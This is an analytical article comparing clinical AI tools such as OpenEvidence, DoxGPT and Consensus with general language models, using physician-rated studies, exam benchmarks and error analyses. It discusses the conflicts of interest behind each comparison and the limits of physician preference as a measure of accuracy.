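These systems have changed a great deal since 2024. In June 2026, Vishwanath, Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone Health published a comparison in *Nature Medicine*. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that the researchers compared OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI (a tool from the publisher of a widely used medical reference) with three general models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Each system answered 500 licensing-exam questions from MedQA, 500 questions from HealthBench (a set of health conversations released by OpenAI) and 100 questions that NYU doctors had put to the hospital's own version of GPT.

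For the 100 real questions, three of 12 physicians scored each answer for correctness, clarity, completeness and safety, without knowing which system had written it. The general models beat both clinical tools on all three sets. On the real questions, OpenEvidence did no better than Google's AI-generated search results, according to Palmer (2026), in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*

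OpenEvidence called for a retraction. It mainly objected that the general models had probably seen the MedQA and HealthBench answers in training. That is a reasonable criticism of the results on those two sets, but the 100 real questions had never been public. The company also objected that the researchers hadn't explained how they chose those questions, and that NYU was building a competing tool. Oermann stands by the study and its disclosures.

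Three days after the paper came out, OpenEvidence approached another group of researchers about a new comparison. In the resulting study, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 physicians compared pairs of answers to 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence, again without knowing which system had written each answer. OpenEvidence came first on accuracy, clinical usefulness, source quality, ease of checking and completeness.

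Physicians preferred OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5 on accuracy in 45.0% of comparisons, preferred GPT-5.5 in 14.7%, and saw no difference in the rest. OpenEvidence's win rate exceeded its loss rate by an average of 24.7 percentage points across the three general models. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro won about as often as they lost.

Doximity, a competitor of OpenEvidence, ran a third comparison in late 2025, reported in *Physician Ratings of Clinical AI Tools* (2026). Physicians entered their own questions into Doximity's tool, DoxGPT, and into other tools, and made 1,315 side-by-side comparisons. Most answers were similar, but physicians who had a preference chose DoxGPT far more often than the other tools.

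| Comparison | Where the questions came from | Who judged | Rated highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low and colleagues | Doctors' requests for evidence, selected by the maker of ChatRWD | 9 physicians, not blinded | ChatRWD |
| Doximity | The judges' own questions | Physicians, who entered the questions themselves | DoxGPT |
| NYU Langone | Questions to the hospital's version of GPT | 12 physicians, blinded | General models |
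| Feng and colleagues | Questions to OpenEvidence | 149 physicians, blinded | OpenEvidence |

In three of the four tests, the highest-rated tool belonged to a company that had helped run the test. In the fourth, the questions came from users of a general model, and general models did best. Doctors probably learn what a tool handles well and send it those questions, so any test built from questions put to one tool is likely to favour that tool. The questions also differed in length. Oermann told Palmer that NYU's doctors tended to ask GPT short questions, while the questions in Feng and colleagues' test were far longer.

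Feng and colleagues planned their analysis in advance, and their lead author and statistician have no ties to OpenEvidence. However, the company supplied the questions, sent out the survey and paid the physicians. Of the 12,000 physicians it emailed, only 1.2% completed the evaluation, and about half of those had an OpenEvidence account. OpenEvidence still led among physicians without an account, though by less, and it also led on questions from HealthBench. The result is therefore fairly good evidence that physicians like OpenEvidence's answers.

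### What a preference measures

A physician comparing two systems can prefer one answer even when both are wrong, for example when both say that one dose of oral cholera vaccine protects a two-year-old.

The physicians also had no reference answer to check against. In half of Feng and colleagues' comparisons, the physician read two answers and rated them on five qualities in less than 127 seconds. The clinicians who answered MedEvidence questions took about ten minutes each, with the studies in front of them.

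OpenEvidence's largest lead, 38.8 points, was for source quality. But in the main analysis, the physicians saw the answers without citations, so they must have judged the sources from mentions in the text, such as the name of a guideline, or from a general impression. Results were similar among the physicians who saw the citations.

Answer length also mattered, as every system won more accuracy comparisons than it lost when its answer was the longer one. GPT-5.5's answer was the shorter one in 83% of its comparisons, which may partly explain why it ranked last. A longer answer may contain more correct information, but it also takes longer to check.

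Physicians who rated the same pair of answers didn't agree closely, with kappas ranging from 0.09 for ease of checking to 0.38, all below the usual threshold for moderate agreement. A single physician's preference is therefore a poor guide to which answer is right, though the low agreement doesn't invalidate an average over more than a thousand comparisons.

Physicians' ratings and comparisons with systematic reviews can rank the same tools differently. NYU's physicians rated OpenEvidence and Google's AI search results about equally, but when Jung and colleagues compared answers with Cochrane conclusions, OpenEvidence did much better than Google's AI Overview. The questions were different, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that physicians' ratings can miss differences in how well answers match the evidence.

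### The perfect exam score

In September 2026, OpenEvidence announced that its Darwin model was the first system to score 100% on MedQA (Bruce, 2026, *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*). Two months earlier, the company's chief executive, Daniel Nadler, had told Palmer that OpenEvidence would not give researchers access for multiple-choice tests.

Nadler's objection to such tests is a good one, and it applies to this score too. The MedQA questions and answers are public, so a model may have learned them in training. Each question has one correct option, so a model never has to recognize conflicting or missing evidence. The test also no longer separates good systems from each other, since even GPT-4o got more than nine in ten questions right without any papers. Finally, a model can score 100% only by repeating any mistakes in the answer key.

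Accuracy can be very different on harder questions. OpenEvidence answered fewer than 45 of 100 tougher medical questions correctly in an unpublished study from December, according to an NBC News report cited by Boing Boing. It is hard to know how much weight to give this result without the questions or the scoring.

### Wrong answers with real references

OpenEvidence's references are nearly always genuine. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of 11 evaluations published between 2024 and 2026, found that the tool avoided fabricated citations and did best on questions that guidelines cover. Its accuracy varied in complex cases, and it sometimes misinterpreted papers it had cited correctly.

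Paije Wilson and four colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison found the same problem with questions about drug treatment. According to WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), a notice from Wisconsin's health librarians, their paper in the *Journal of the American College of Clinical Pharmacy* describes inaccurate answers and inaccurate summaries of the cited sources. The notice gives no examples and no error rate. The finding still matters because some doctors trust OpenEvidence most for drug questions. Adam Rodman, a physician and researcher, told Spichak that he uses it for simple lookups such as a dose, and takes difficult cases to a general model.

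This kind of error is hard to notice. If an answer applied the Dhaka trial's overall efficacy to a two-year-old, the link would work and the number would be in the paper. To catch the mistake, a doctor would have to open the paper and find the result for young children.

In July 2026, OpenEvidence (2026) launched EvidenceGrade, which rates the quality of the evidence behind each answer and, the company says, follows the GRADE framework. The feature addresses a real weakness, as the company concedes that AI summaries tend to gloss over differences in the quality of their sources. All the comparisons above used earlier versions of OpenEvidence.

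However, EvidenceGrade rates the cited studies, not the answer. An answer that misreports an excellent trial could therefore get a high grade. The grade also can't reflect a contrary trial that the search missed. Since experienced reviewers often disagree on GRADE ratings, a fair test would compare the tool's grades with those of several of them.

### Advice that is missing

The best evidence in favour of the clinical tools comes from *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025), a study led by researchers at Stanford and Harvard. They took 100 cases from questions that general doctors had sent to specialists, then listed 4,249 actions a doctor might take in response. At least three board-certified physicians rated each action for benefit and harm. A system made an error if it recommended a harmful action or left out a needed one.

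In the July 2026 version, four clinical tools (OpenEvidence, Doximity, Amboss and Glass Health) made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases. The differences among these four could be due to chance. General models made such errors in 8.9% to 24.6% of cases. Doing nothing would have been a severe error in 37% of cases.

More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The scoring is strict and can mark an action as missing even if the answer implied it. But omissions are the errors a doctor is least likely to notice, because an incomplete answer looks like a complete one.

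These rates may not apply exactly to the product a doctor uses, because the researchers got them through a direct software connection. Every product they tested both ways had scored lower weeks earlier, when they typed the 100 cases in by hand. The companies may have improved their systems between the two rounds. The researchers had also released some of the cases before the later round, but they kept 70% private and found no sign that any system had memorized the public ones.

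Wu and colleagues tested advice about a patient and did not evaluate citations. A system can recommend the right drug without correctly describing the evidence for it, so a low rate of harmful errors is encouraging but doesn't show that the verdicts match the research.

### The Consensus app

The search engine Consensus comes closest to giving a yes/no verdict, because its Consensus Meter counts how many papers answer yes or no. It has had much less testing than OpenEvidence. Apata, Kwok and Lee (2025), in *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Academic Research*, searched 210 databases in December 2024 and found five studies that had used Consensus, all to find or summarize literature. None measured how many relevant papers it found or how many of its results were relevant, and none compared its speed with an ordinary database's.

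Apata and colleagues searched only for the phrases "Consensus App" and "Consensus AI", so they could have missed studies that call the product simply "Consensus". They also cite a test in which librarians in Hong Kong asked several tools whether sleeping less leads to weight gain. Consensus cited about ten studies and Elicit four, but the number of citations is weak evidence of whether the answer was right.

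Labenbacher and colleagues' test with retracted papers and Tay's chess question each exposed a weakness in Consensus, but neither measured how often the Meter is right. Researchers could easily measure this by entering the questions from a few hundred Cochrane reviews and comparing the Meter's largest category with the reviewers' conclusion. They would have to exclude the reviews from the count, or the Meter's result would include the answer it was being tested on.

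### Does the wording of a question change the answer?

A reliable system should give consistent answers however a doctor phrases a question. "Does magnesium reduce deaths after a heart attack?" and "Does magnesium fail to reduce deaths after a heart attack?" should get opposite answers if the evidence is clear, and "not enough information" both times if it isn't. A system that answers "yes" to both is simply agreeing with the way each question is phrased.

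A system that turns "Why does magnesium help?" into a search for the benefits of magnesium could retrieve mostly favourable papers, and even an accurate summary of them would then mislead the doctor. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Feng and colleagues tested leading or negated questions. Feng and colleagues also had a language model lightly rewrite the doctors' questions to remove identifying details, which may have removed some of the original phrasing too.

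Wu and colleagues tested irrelevant changes by having specialists choose ten alterations to each case that should not affect the advice, such as an extra item of medical history. Every system did worse on the altered cases, and the clinical tools' scores fell less than the general models' did. But the researchers tracked each system's worst score as they added versions of a case, and that score can never rise with more attempts. Some of the decline would therefore appear even if a doctor entered the same question several times and got slightly different answers. The smaller decline still suggests that the clinical tools are steadier than the general models.

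When Wu and colleagues added an instruction to the question asking for a complete answer within a set length, the general models improved and the clinical tools got worse. The companies behind the clinical tools have probably already built in similar instructions, so a phrase that improves ChatGPT's answers may make OpenEvidence's worse.

### Do doctors notice when the answer is wrong?

Developers expect doctors to check the answers. Wu and colleagues studied how doctors use AI advice in a randomized trial in which 101 general physicians each wrote plans for six cases. The physicians could use only conventional resources for two cases, conventional resources and a GPT-5.4 chat window for another two, and anything they liked for the last two.

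Physicians scored higher with AI than without it, but lower than many AI systems alone. They sent GPT-5.4 fewer than two messages per case on average and often left out its good advice. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did and higher than GPT-5.4. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, which rewards completeness, because some physicians may not have thought routine counselling or follow-up belonged in their plan.

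OpenEvidence (2026) publicized a different result from the same trial. When physicians could use anything, they used OpenEvidence in 22.3% of responses and all other outside chatbots combined in 19.8%. That is 45 against 40 of 202 responses, a difference that could easily be chance. Physicians' choice of tool also reflects habit and price, not just quality.

The trial shows that doctors ignore good advice, but it can't show how often they accept bad advice because the researchers did not plant any errors. A direct test would give doctors answers with a known mistake, some with references and some without, and count how many doctors repeated the mistake. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment on automation bias (the tendency to follow a machine even when it is wrong) among radiologists reading mammograms. A doctor can check a cited answer more easily than a judgement about an image, but only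 by taking time to open the paper.

The systematic review of OpenEvidence evaluations found that the tool reinforced clinicians' decisions more often than it changed them. This is harmless when the clinician is already right, but an answer with references could make a mistake harder to correct.

Nadler argues that doctors can judge the tool's accuracy for themselves. According to the company, they start with questions whose answers they know and move on to others once they trust it. But familiar questions are usually easier, so a correct answer on whether the oral cholera vaccine works is little evidence that the tool would be right about whether one dose protects a two-year-old. In Wang and Chen's test, GPT-5 without any papers was much less accurate on rarely cited reviews than on famous ones. Retrieval may narrow that gap, but in Low and colleagues' test OpenEvidence also did far better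 where published studies existed.
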